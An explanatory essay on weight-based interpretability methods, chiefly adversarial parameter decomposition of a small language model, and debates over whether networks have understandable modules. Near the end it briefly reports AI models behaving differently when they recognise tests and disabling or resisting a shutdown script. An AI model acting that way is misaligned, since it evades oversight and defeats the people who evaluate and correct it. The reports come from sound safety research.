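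## A language model split into parts of its weights

Some methods, unlike the local interaction basis, describe a layer's activity using far more features than the layer has dimensions. A newer family of methods splits the model's weights into parts instead of describing its activity. In 2026, researchers applied one of these newer methods to a small but complete language model.

### From activity to weights

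A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activity $h$ as a sum of directions from a long list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant and each $d_i$ is a direction, called a feature. There are many more features than the layer has dimensions, and training makes almost all the strengths $f_i$ zero for any one input. A *transcoder* imitates a calculation instead of describing its result. It predicts the output of a block of neurons from the block's input, using a wider layer in which only a few features are active at once. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, one feature can contribute to the output of several layers.

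*Interpretability in Parameter Space* criticizes features found in activity on several grounds. They reproduce the activity with significant errors, they do not seem to be the one natural set of units, and their geometric arrangement remains unexplained. Another common criticism is *feature splitting*, where lengthening the list of features can replace one broad feature with several narrow ones. For example, separate features for years, prices and page numbers might replace a single feature for numbers. In the extreme case, a method could give every training example its own feature, which would reproduce the data without explaining anything.

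A transcoder is also a different network from the one under study. It is wider and often uses different nonlinear units, so it can reach similar outputs through a different calculation. Goodfire, a company that employs several of the researchers who split weights, says that reading a model's activations doesn't immediately explain the computations behind them. These critics have a rival method to promote, but have also tested some of their complaints.

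*Parameter decomposition* treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of other vectors, called parameter components, each meant to carry one mechanism. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue using many neurons in several layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* argues that a single vector of weights would still implement that fact. Removing this vector should change the output when the network uses the fact, and not otherwise. The weight masks of Csordás and colleagues keep or remove each weight as a whole, whereas a component can contain part of a weight's value.

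### Four demands and a small example

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, make four demands of the components. Each demand rules out a way of cheating.

| Demand | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The components add up to the original weights | Replacing the network with a different one |
| Each input needs as few components as possible | Components that all take part in everything |
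| Removing unneeded components, in any combination and by any amount, leaves the output the same | Components invented to fit single examples |
| Each component is as simple as possible | Calling the whole network one component |

The two-neuron layer that held $a - b$ and $a + b$ can show how the demands work. Suppose the next layer has to double $a$, leave $b$ alone and store the result in the same way, as $2a - b$ and $2a + b$. The weights that do this, $W$, split into two components:

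$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}}_{B}$$

Component A adds the two activations to get $2a$ and sends the result to both neurons. Component B uses their difference to send $-b$ to the first neuron and $b$ to the second. Both matrices are *rank-one*, meaning each reads from a single input direction and writes to a single output direction. Every weight in $W$ contains a share of both components, so sorting whole weights into groups could not separate the two jobs.

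| Input | Full output | Output without A | Output without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 3,\ b = 0$ | (6, 6) | (0, 0) | (6, 6) |
| $a = 0,\ b = 1$ | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| $a = 3,\ b = 1$ | (5, 7) | (−1, 1) | (6, 6) |

The first two inputs each need only one component. We could also split $W$ by putting each neuron's incoming weights in a separate component. Those components would be rank-one and add up to $W$, but all three inputs would need both of them. The second demand therefore favours A and B. If $a$ and $b$ were never zero, every input would need both components under either split, so the demand would favour neither.

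A pair of useless components shows why the third demand covers every combination. If we add a component C, which contributes $4a$ to the first neuron, and its exact opposite, −C, the four components still add up to $W$. When $a = 3$, removing both C and −C leaves the output at (6, 6), but removing only −C changes it to (18, 6). Both therefore count as needed whenever $a$ is present, so the second demand pushes training to remove them.

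The same rule excludes a decomposition that merely memorises the data. Such a decomposition could have one component for each training example, which reproduces the right output, and a leftover component that makes the sum equal the model's weights. Each example would seem to need only its own component, but restoring some of the others would usually ruin the output, so the decomposition fails the third demand.

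### From attributions to an adversary

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then ran the network with only the $k$ highest-scoring components and trained them to match the original output. A second loss term kept the sum of the components close to the original weights, and a third penalised components that used many directions. The method found the known mechanisms in three toy networks, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons.

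The method would have needed enormous computing resources to use on a language model. Every component was as large as the whole network, so splitting 28 million weights into 10,000 components would take 280 billion numbers. Someone also had to choose $k$ in advance, and it worked only within a narrow range of settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) adds that gradients often give poor estimates of what a network's output depends on.

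Their own method, published in June 2025, splits each weight matrix into rank-one *subcomponents*:

$$W \approx \sum_{c} u_c\, v_c^{\top}$$

Subcomponent $c$ reads along direction $v_c$ and writes along direction $u_c$. Specifying a subcomponent of a 768-by-3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. There can be more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. If a mechanism uses several directions or layers, researchers have to assemble it from subcomponents afterwards.

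Small networks replace the gradient estimates. They learn to predict the *causal importance* of each subcomponent for each input, a number $g$ between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, and one with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength. Training penalises changes in the network's output and also penalises high importance, so it favours calling a subcomponent unimportant wherever the network can do without it. This method worked on all the earlier toy networks and on two harder ones that had been unmanageable for the attribution-based method.

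Random removal is a weak test, however, because errors tend to cancel. Suppose 100 subcomponents count as unneeded, and half add 0.1 to an output while half subtract 0.1. Keeping a random share of each typically changes the output by about 0.3, but keeping all those that add and removing all those that subtract changes it by 5.

The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for such bad combinations. A second optimiser adjusts the values of $r$ to make the output as wrong as possible, while the main training reduces that error. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, without this adversary, decompositions could perform well under random removal and still fail badly in the worst case.

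An adversary that could choose a new combination for every input would be too strict a test. With superposition, idle circuits may contribute many small errors that normally cancel, as in the example of 100 subcomponents. The adversary would exploit these errors and make nearly every circuit seem necessary. When testing a finished decomposition, the researchers therefore make the adversary use one combination for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find general faults.

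The 2026 method also adds a penalty on subcomponents that are needed for many inputs, because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes fit into one rank-one matrix. For example, one mechanism may use positive values along the reading direction while the other uses negative values. The penalty grows slightly faster than the number of times a subcomponent is needed, so splitting one that is needed 500 times in a batch into two that are each needed 250 times lowers the penalty by about 11%.

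The small networks that predicted importance in 2025 each received only a measure of how strongly the input matched one subcomponent's reading direction. The 2026 version uses a much larger network, a transformer that receives the activity entering every weight matrix. Judging by its published dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times the number of weights that the method splits up. The subcomponents are simple, but the rule for when each one matters is contained in this transformer, which nobody has interpreted.

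### How much of the model the parts reproduce

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on a varied collection of text called the Pile. They split 24 weight matrices with 28 million weights in total, and left out the weights that convert tokens into activity and activity back into tokens. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were used. Processing a token required 205 of them on average.

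They then measured how well the model predicted text with different sets of subcomponents. The last column compares each result with the original model partway through training.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
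| Only the needed ones | 2.94 | 12% |

With only the needed subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. Restoring random amounts of the supposedly unneeded ones improves its predictions, so those subcomponents must contribute to them. The result still compares well with an earlier one the researchers cite, in which replacing the activity of a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction reduced that model's performance to the equivalent of 10% of its training. But GPT-4 is a far larger model, and such comparisons depend on how efficiently each model was trained.

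The decomposition also withstands only a limited adversarial search. The KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents are therefore essential to the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues think a decomposition could be much more robust than this one, though they do not want complete robustness. They don't know how much robustness is enough to combine explanations of single examples into an explanation of the whole model.

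### Compared with transcoders

Transcoders replace only the blocks of neurons, not attention, so the researchers compared the methods on those blocks. They replaced all four blocks at once and measured how much the loss rose. Weight subcomponents gave a lower loss than ordinary or cross-layer transcoders at the same sparsity, under each of three ways of counting the active parts.

That comparison favoured the new method, because it was trained on the model's final output while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activity. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the advantage disappeared. Some of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the weight subcomponents.

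But the transcoders worked well only under the conditions they had trained in. Some had trained only with the original model's activity as input. When they received activity that earlier transcoders had altered, the loss rose by between 2.9 and 3.5. The weight subcomponents raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 under every condition. This is good evidence that transcoders can find solutions specific to their training set-up, and that the weight subcomponents do so less.

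The researchers also tested for feature splitting. They gave their method between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, and it always used between 6,500 and 7,000 by the count in this test. The number of features that transcoders used grew roughly in line with the number available. Moreover, 57% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of the weight subcomponents. This second comparison is weaker, because two runs of the weight method often fail to produce close matches of any kind. The steady number of subcomponents is more convincing. (An earlier toy experiment with the 2025 method had shown something like splitting, which the researchers later traced to a mathematical error.)

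The subcomponents were no easier to interpret than ordinary transcoder features. In the test, a language model was given several texts in which a subcomponent mattered and one in which it didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. With importance values below 0.1 ignored, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained on each layer's activity, and better than those trained on the final output.

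### Attention shared among heads

The method can also split up attention, which transcoders do not. At each position in a text, an attention head computes a *query* and compares it with a *key* from each position up to that point. The head copies more information from positions whose keys match the query better. It uses weight matrices to compute queries and keys, so splitting those matrices splits each match into contributions from pairs of subcomponents, one for the query and one for the key.

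In the second layer of this model, one attention head attended mainly to the previous token, and several others did so to a lesser extent. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one pair of subcomponents was responsible for this behaviour in all of these heads. The model needed both for nearly every token. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had almost no effect. Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, which here would have split one mechanism into several.

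The same query subcomponent also worked with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and brackets. This pair directed attention to earlier boundaries in the text, and different heads attended over different distances.

A third, more specialised behaviour was detecting phrases such as "it is" and "there are". It involved one query subcomponent that responded to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and two key subcomponents, one mainly for "it" and the other mainly for "there". The detector was crude, since a verb could match an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence for these last two behaviours is weaker because it consists mainly of interaction strengths and example texts, without an ablation like the one for the previous-token pair.

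### A pronoun and a bracket

The researchers also traced predictions from input to output. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 59%. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicted "her" when the adversary removed others, which left 150.

The two strongest paths through this circuit made sense. One carried information about being female from "princess" to the position of "lost", using the general previous-token attention in the last layer. The other responded to the verb "lost" and made a pronoun more likely. Removing one subcomponent of the first path from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his".

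Without the adversary, the same search kept only six subcomponents, which formed almost exactly these two paths. On their own, they gave "her" a probability of 90%, higher than in the full model. But when the adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to keep, the probability fell below 0.05%. The six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, but they don't include the parts that suppress competing answers. Drori raised a similar concern about pruned circuits in sparse transformers.

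*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a forum post announcing the paper of the same title, says that this casts doubt on the circuits found by most other methods, because those methods don't use an adversary. The warning is reasonable, but the larger circuit isn't complete either, since under adversarial removal it gave "her" a probability of 44%, compared with 59% for the full model.

For "The prince lost", the search found 160 subcomponents, and 95 of them also appeared at the same positions in the circuit for "princess". The small circuit for "prince" had no path devoted to being male. Its subcomponents responded to both men and women, though more often to men. They predicted "his" when applied to the princess sentence. This suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them.

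A second example used the text "< u , v", which the model should continue with ">". The model gave this symbol a probability of 55%. The circuit had 158 subcomponents, many of them specialised for brackets. Removing two of them from the full model reduced the probability of ">" to 5%, and some of the lost probability went to other closing symbols. Removing the circuit's attention outputs in the third layer lowered the probability of ">" to 2% and raised that of a round closing bracket from 8% to 28%. The model still tended to close the bracket but no longer favoured the correct kind. This is a fairly specific loss, though Bushnaq and colleagues measured it on only one short text.

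These circuits show how strongly each subcomponent influenced later ones on a particular text, but they are not enough to calculate the model's output. The influences are estimated from gradients, which can be misleading where attention is close to its maximum.

### Rewriting one subcomponent

If a subcomponent carries one mechanism, changing it should change one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They found six subcomponents in the third layer that responded to the first character of an emoticon but responded little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the writing direction of one of these subcomponents with a direction that makes the letter "o" more likely. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

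For comparison, they trained small additions to the same weight matrix, a standard technique called LoRA. With ten training examples, LoRA changed the predictions for nearby tokens less than the manual edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, it did better than the manual edit on both measures. The manual edit needed no training examples, but the researchers say they picked a favourable case in which a few subcomponents dealt only with emoticons.

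*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, an exploratory hackathon project, later used the same model and decomposition to control further training. Performance improved immediately when the project switched to training a single subcomponent associated only with German. This result also suggests that the subcomponents correspond to something real, but it is one case in the same small model.

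### Whether these parts are modules

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that networks are modular, in the sense that different inputs use different mechanisms. They reason that otherwise nobody could split a network into functional units. Their experiment therefore does not directly test modularity. Training penalises every subcomponent that counts as needed, so it would favour a sparse description of any network. So the important result is how well the sparse description works, and the needed subcomponents reproduce only part of the model's ability. Splitting an untrained network in the same way would help show how much of the sparsity comes from learning, but the paper does not include this control.

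A rank-one subcomponent is more like an enzyme than an organ. An enzyme performs one reaction as part of many larger processes. A liver is a module because its many cells interact mostly with one another, but a subcomponent has no internal parts that could interact. It only measures its input along one direction and writes along another.

Some subcomponents come close to being modules in the functional sense. The best candidates are those for emoticons, because the researchers also measured how their edit affected other text. The previous-token pair is a poor candidate because nearly every prediction uses it.

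Groups of subcomponents would be a better match for organs. The researchers developed a way to merge subcomponents that the model tends to need at the same position in the text. One resulting group responded to left angled brackets and had subcomponents in two layers. But the researchers rarely used the groups, because single subcomponents were usually understandable by themselves. They also did not carefully tune the setting that controls group size. Because the method considers only subcomponents needed at the same position, it can miss a mechanism like the one for "her", which begins at "princess" and ends at "lost".

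Some early evidence bears on the structural sense of a module. In each block of neurons, Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how much every pair of subcomponents interacted, based on whether they affected the same neurons and whether the model needed them at the same time. Most interactions were weak. Many of the strong ones were within groups, and others involved a few subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. Modules with some shared machinery would produce roughly this pattern. But the pattern is partly built in, because the method grouped subcomponents that were needed at the same time, and the interaction score also rises when subcomponents are needed at the same time. The second layer had so many strong interactions that the researchers suspect its decomposition went wrong.

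The researchers are more optimistic about applying the method to larger models. Their announcement describes it as more or less ready for models that people care about, though in the paper they expect that it will need further improvement. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the method relies on each subcomponent mattering for only a few tokens. One of the researchers replied that it can find mechanisms that are almost always active, such as the previous-token pair, but that it would be hard to separate many circuits in one layer if all of them were active at every position. The two-neuron layer has the same problem when $a$ and $b$ are never zero.

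A more basic concern is whether repeating the method produces the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it five times with different random starting points. They matched each part from one run with the most similar part from another and averaged the similarity scores. A score of 1 means identical directions, and 0 means directions at right angles.

| Parts compared | Average similarity between runs |
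|---|---|
| Writing directions of subcomponents | 0.48 |
| Reading directions of subcomponents | 0.52 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| Transcoder features, trained on each layer's activity | 0.81 |
| Transcoder features, trained on the final output | 0.44 |

Before training, the writing and reading directions had a similarity of 0.13 and whole subcomponents had a similarity of 0.01, so the trained runs are far more similar than chance would explain. But the runs don't produce the same set of parts, and ordinary transcoders are much more consistent. The researchers aren't sure how much this matters, because they suspect a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

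## What finding modules proves and what it is good for

If a network has many equally faithful decompositions, nobody can call one of them *the* network's modules. John Wentworth is more hopeful, because he thinks a system's natural parts are facts about the system, which researchers have to discover. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he describes a common mistake. Someone represents a system in units that suit it badly, such as the branches of a decision tree, and needs an enormous number of them to describe it accurately. The person then concludes that the system is hopelessly complicated, when only the description is.

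A decision tree runs one test on its input at a time, and each result determines the next test. Suppose a network computes whether a string of 20 bits contains an odd number of ones. A chain of 19 XOR modules can do this. A decision tree has to check all 20 bits, so it needs a separate branch for each of the 1,048,576 possible strings. Someone who saw only the tree would have little reason to suspect that 19 simple modules could compute the same result.

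Wentworth thinks interpretability researchers make this mistake when they treat neurons, directions in activity or low-rank pieces of weight matrices as the natural units. When one neuron responds to several unrelated things, he blames the choice of units rather than the network. By that standard, the rank-one subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues used are also a guess about the natural units.

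As a student, Wentworth argued to a professor that people shouldn't expect to understand evolved systems, because organisms did not evolve to be understandable. He changed his mind largely because of a textbook by Uri Alon, who had worked with Kashtan on changing goals. Real networks of transcription factors do not look random at all, even though mutations can easily make any transcription factor regulate any other. Wentworth adds that in about 2014 most people thought neural networks were inscrutable, until the researcher Chris Olah published pictures showing what individual neurons responded to.

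This is encouraging, but a textbook about mechanisms that biologists understand can't show how much of biology is understandable. The argument is also hard to refute, because after any failed search someone can say that the researchers looked for the wrong units. The argument gives researchers a reason to keep looking, but evidence for modules has to come from particular units that pass particular tests.

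John Wentworth has tried to replace the guessing with theory. His main tool is the *natural latent*, roughly a summary that one can recover from many separate parts of a system and that accounts for all the information distant parts carry about each other. For example, one can measure the temperature of a gas in any corner of its box, and once it is known, measuring one corner gives no further information about another. According to his 2025 update, the theory describes which information the parts of a physical system share, but explains much less about how to represent that information or about the laws that connect one quantity to another. It explains even less about how a trained network stores such quantities, so researchers can't yet use it to decide which units to use.

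He also asks why technical descriptions are so often drawn as boxes and connecting lines, as in circuit diagrams. A commenter suggested that people cannot follow many causes at once, so they draw diagrams only where a few causes matter. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because the diagram would need arrows in every direction. If the commenter is right, some of the modularity we see comes from what we choose to describe.

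### Many explanations for one small network

With a flexible enough description, a search for better units may find modules in anything. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured this risk in a network so small that they could list the possible explanations. The network computed XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

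They first ran every possible part of the network with everything else removed. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these 85 circuits as a logic gate, and often found several interpretations. For example, suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count 1 and 2 as "on", the neuron computes OR. If we count only 2 as "on", it computes AND. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

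They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They counted 56 suitable ways to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT, but tried only two. For each, they replaced neurons' values with values from other inputs and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

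When the size of each hidden layer increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so spare capacity may cause part of the ambiguity.

These counts somewhat overstate the problem. Two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two explanations, and a network can contain several working circuits at once. Each circuit also only had to work with the rest of the network removed. Bushnaq and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the output stay the same when any combination of the removed parts is restored, which would probably rule out many of the 85. Still, an explanation can score perfectly on the usual tests without being the only one.

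Whether it matters that a network has more than one working explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict a network's output could likewise use any explanation that works. Having several matters much more to someone who wants to remove a capability, because after they delete one circuit, another may still produce the same behavior.

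### Maps that do the work themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens when a description can use curved axes as well as rotated or slanted straight ones. Their test was the *interchange intervention*. The experimenter runs a network on two inputs and transforms a layer's activity with a reversible map. They replace one block of the transformed activity from the first input with the same block from the second, reverse the transformation, and let the network continue. If the output changes as some algorithm predicts, that counts as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

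Sutter and colleagues proved that, if the map can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task will perfectly match *any* algorithm for that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer's activity still identifies the input, and that for every possible output there is some activity in each layer that would produce it. Under these assumptions, the map can in effect look up the algorithm's output after the swap and give the network an activity that leads to it, so the experimenter credits the network with computation that the map performs.

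Such maps can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each test sentence introduced two people and described one giving something to the other, but stopped before the recipient's name, which the model had to supply. The proposed algorithm kept track of the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, models of every size matched this algorithm 100% of the time before training, when their weights were still random. After full training, the two smallest models matched it less well. In a simpler yes-or-no task, a small untrained network matched an algorithm more than 80% of the time.

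The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map gave an almost perfect match from the start. Restricting the map to rotating or reflecting the axes helped, because the match then improved roughly when the model did. Even this map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so part of that score may also have come from the map rather than the model.

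The theorem doesn't undermine the modules that Saha and colleagues found in recurrent networks, because a fixed matrix cannot look up answers in this way. It does limit the reply that some other description might reveal order in the network trained to draw a skull, since some description almost certainly would if given enough freedom.

### Checks for a claim of modules

A claim to have found modules is more believable if the method of description could not easily have created them. Researchers can restrict the method before they search, for example by requiring axes at right angles or capping the amount of stretching. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the limit, so it is best to report results at several levels, as Saha and colleagues did. It also helps to check which parts of the method remain unrestricted. In the weight decomposition, each component is simple, but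 a large transformer that nobody has interpreted determines when the component matters.

Researchers should also run the same search on cases where it ought to fail. Shuffling the labels shows how much structure the search finds when none is there, and using an untrained network shows how much comes from the architecture and the data rather than learning. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, give an example from image classifiers. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier's decision. A 2020 study found that one method's maps barely changed when layers of the classifier were filled with random values, so the maps could not have depended much on what the classifier had learned.

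Next, the modules should predict the results of interventions on new data. Interventions are necessary because a network can carry information it never uses. The new data should also differ from the old in some way that matters. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps worked on new sentences, but the match was poor when those sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe similar failures. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to quite different kinds in another collection of text. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, but those components explained less when the task's format changed slightly.

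Finally, researchers should repeat the work from different random starting points. If two searches of the same network find different modules, the method has not reliably identified them. This is a serious weakness of the weight decomposition, whose subcomponents differed a lot between runs. Differences between separately trained networks may be real, just as bacteria with similar modularity scores can divide their metabolism very differently. It would also help to compare the effects of removing the parts found in each run, since parts that look different could have the same effects.

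### What modules would make easier

The main practical benefit of modules is that people would have fewer interactions to consider. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs. If the parts divide into 100 modules of ten, there are 4,500 pairs of parts within modules and 4,950 pairs of modules. The total is 9,450, about a fiftieth of the original number.

The best evidence that people can study a network one part at a time comes from sparse transformers. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) compares their circuits with one that other researchers found in 2022 for supplying the second person's name. The 2022 circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while the sparse transformers' circuits for roughly similar behaviours contain about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao writes that a day's work is often enough to understand one of these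 smaller circuits fully. But these models were trained to be sparse, and random neurons in them are usually much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Drori's results also cast doubt on whether such circuits always work as the full model does.

Modules should also let people combine explanations of separate parts into an explanation of the whole. This fails when parts can stand in for each other. If either of two parts is enough for some task, removing either one alone does no harm, so separate experiments would suggest that neither matters. Yet removing both ruins performance. Language models do something like this, called *self-repair*, and Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) lists it among the reasons complete reverse-engineering still seems far off.

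Gao proposes a direct test of whether explanations of a model's features together account for its behavior. Researchers would write an explanation of when each feature is active, use the explanations to predict the features' activity, and run the model on the predicted values. If the explanations are good, the model should work as well as before. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures that researchers have thought of, so researchers use weaker ones. The weight decomposition doesn't fully account for the model's behavior either, since the model predicts text much less well with only the subcomponents that count as needed.

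A third benefit would be predictable edits. The rewritten emoticon subcomponent is a small success of this kind, in a favourable case. Edits can be useful without modules, but it is harder to know what they have changed. In 2025 Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's team notes that this direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case the edit could have caused some of the 8%. The team doubts this, but a well-understood module for recognising tests would make it easier to rule out.

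Knowing a model's modules would also help people find a particular capability. Some capabilities do have rough locations. In one model, disabling a small set of neurons badly damaged predictions of Chinese text and hardly affected English. Safety testers often want to show that a model *lacks* some dangerous capability, which would require a complete list of its modules and an explanation of each one. No decomposition so far reproduces enough of a language model to provide such a list.

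### The case for partial understanding

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up completely reverse-engineering networks as its main goal. It recommended that more researchers work on specific safety problems, using the simplest method that works. Its leading example is the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model and the direction they subtracted came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

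The team had also been disappointed by sparse autoencoders, which it studied for much of 2024. It had mostly measured how accurately they reproduced a model's activity, which did not show what they were good for. In practical tests, classifiers built from autoencoder features mostly didn't perform better on unfamiliar data, as the team had expected them to. The autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that distinguish people and places the model has learned about from those it hasn't.

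Sometimes the team did not need to look inside a model at all. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of mathematics problems and was told that it would be shut down before the end. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted.)

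The team suspects that networks have some clear structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. If so, researchers could learn a lot from the clear part and accept that they won't understand the rest. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, took a similar view in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should help a good deal if other safety methods fill the gaps.

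Leo Gao replied a few days after the team's post, comparing the use of methods that work for unknown reasons to fixing a program by changing settings until the fault disappears. The fix may stop working at any time, and nobody will know why. Someone who understands why a method works has a better chance of noticing when a new kind of model will break it. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that scientists like Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would be useful, and might never have done it if they had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years.

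Google DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should keep trying for complete understanding, so much of this dispute is about how to divide researchers' time. The Claude example shows that researchers can learn something important about a model without finding its modules, but it concerned a behaviour they already suspected and could measure from outside. Partial understanding helps much less in showing that a model contains nothing else to worry about.

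### The case that networks are too complex

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the search for mechanisms will probably fail altogether. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. The weights of an advanced AI model take up terabytes, while a person can keep roughly a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

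Their argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole model, but weaker against a long explanation made of short parts. Nobody can remember an entire encyclopedia, but anyone can read its article on the liver, which is correct even if they haven't read the one on the lungs. A model's size is therefore less of an obstacle to explaining it than interaction between its parts.

A commenter on Gao's post argued that being certain about one part of a model requires knowledge of the whole model, because one has to show that nothing hidden elsewhere would change the conclusion. This version of the objection is harder to answer. Separate modules would reduce the problem, because one would only have to check the few connections between them, but the parts found so far are not that separate. In the weight decomposition, an adversary could still ruin the model's output by choosing which supposedly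 unneeded subcomponents to remove.

The comparison with weather is closer to Wentworth's argument than it first appears, because both are about choosing good units. For most purposes, temperature and pressure are better units for describing air than molecules are. Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to start with patterns of activity across many neurons, which Hendrycks and others have used to make models more honest and harder to attack. Wentworth would count these patterns as one more guess about the units. The guess may be good, but it has to pass the same checks as any other.

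Hendrycks and Hiscott also list a decade of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, and they call the returns "roughly nonexistent". They wrote this in May 2025, before the work on sparse transformers and before anyone had split the weights of a complete language model. Both are real progress, but on small models. Gao does not expect the sparse method itself to scale to the most capable models, but hopes that studying small ones will reveal patterns that make larger ones easier to understand.

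Their point about unusual cases has been answered less fully. Existing decompositions lose part of a model's ability, and an average loss doesn't show which part. If the lost ability mostly concerns rare situations, a decomposition could look quite accurate and still be a poor guide to the behaviour that safety researchers most need to predict. One could test this by comparing the original model with its decomposition separately on common and rare kinds of text.
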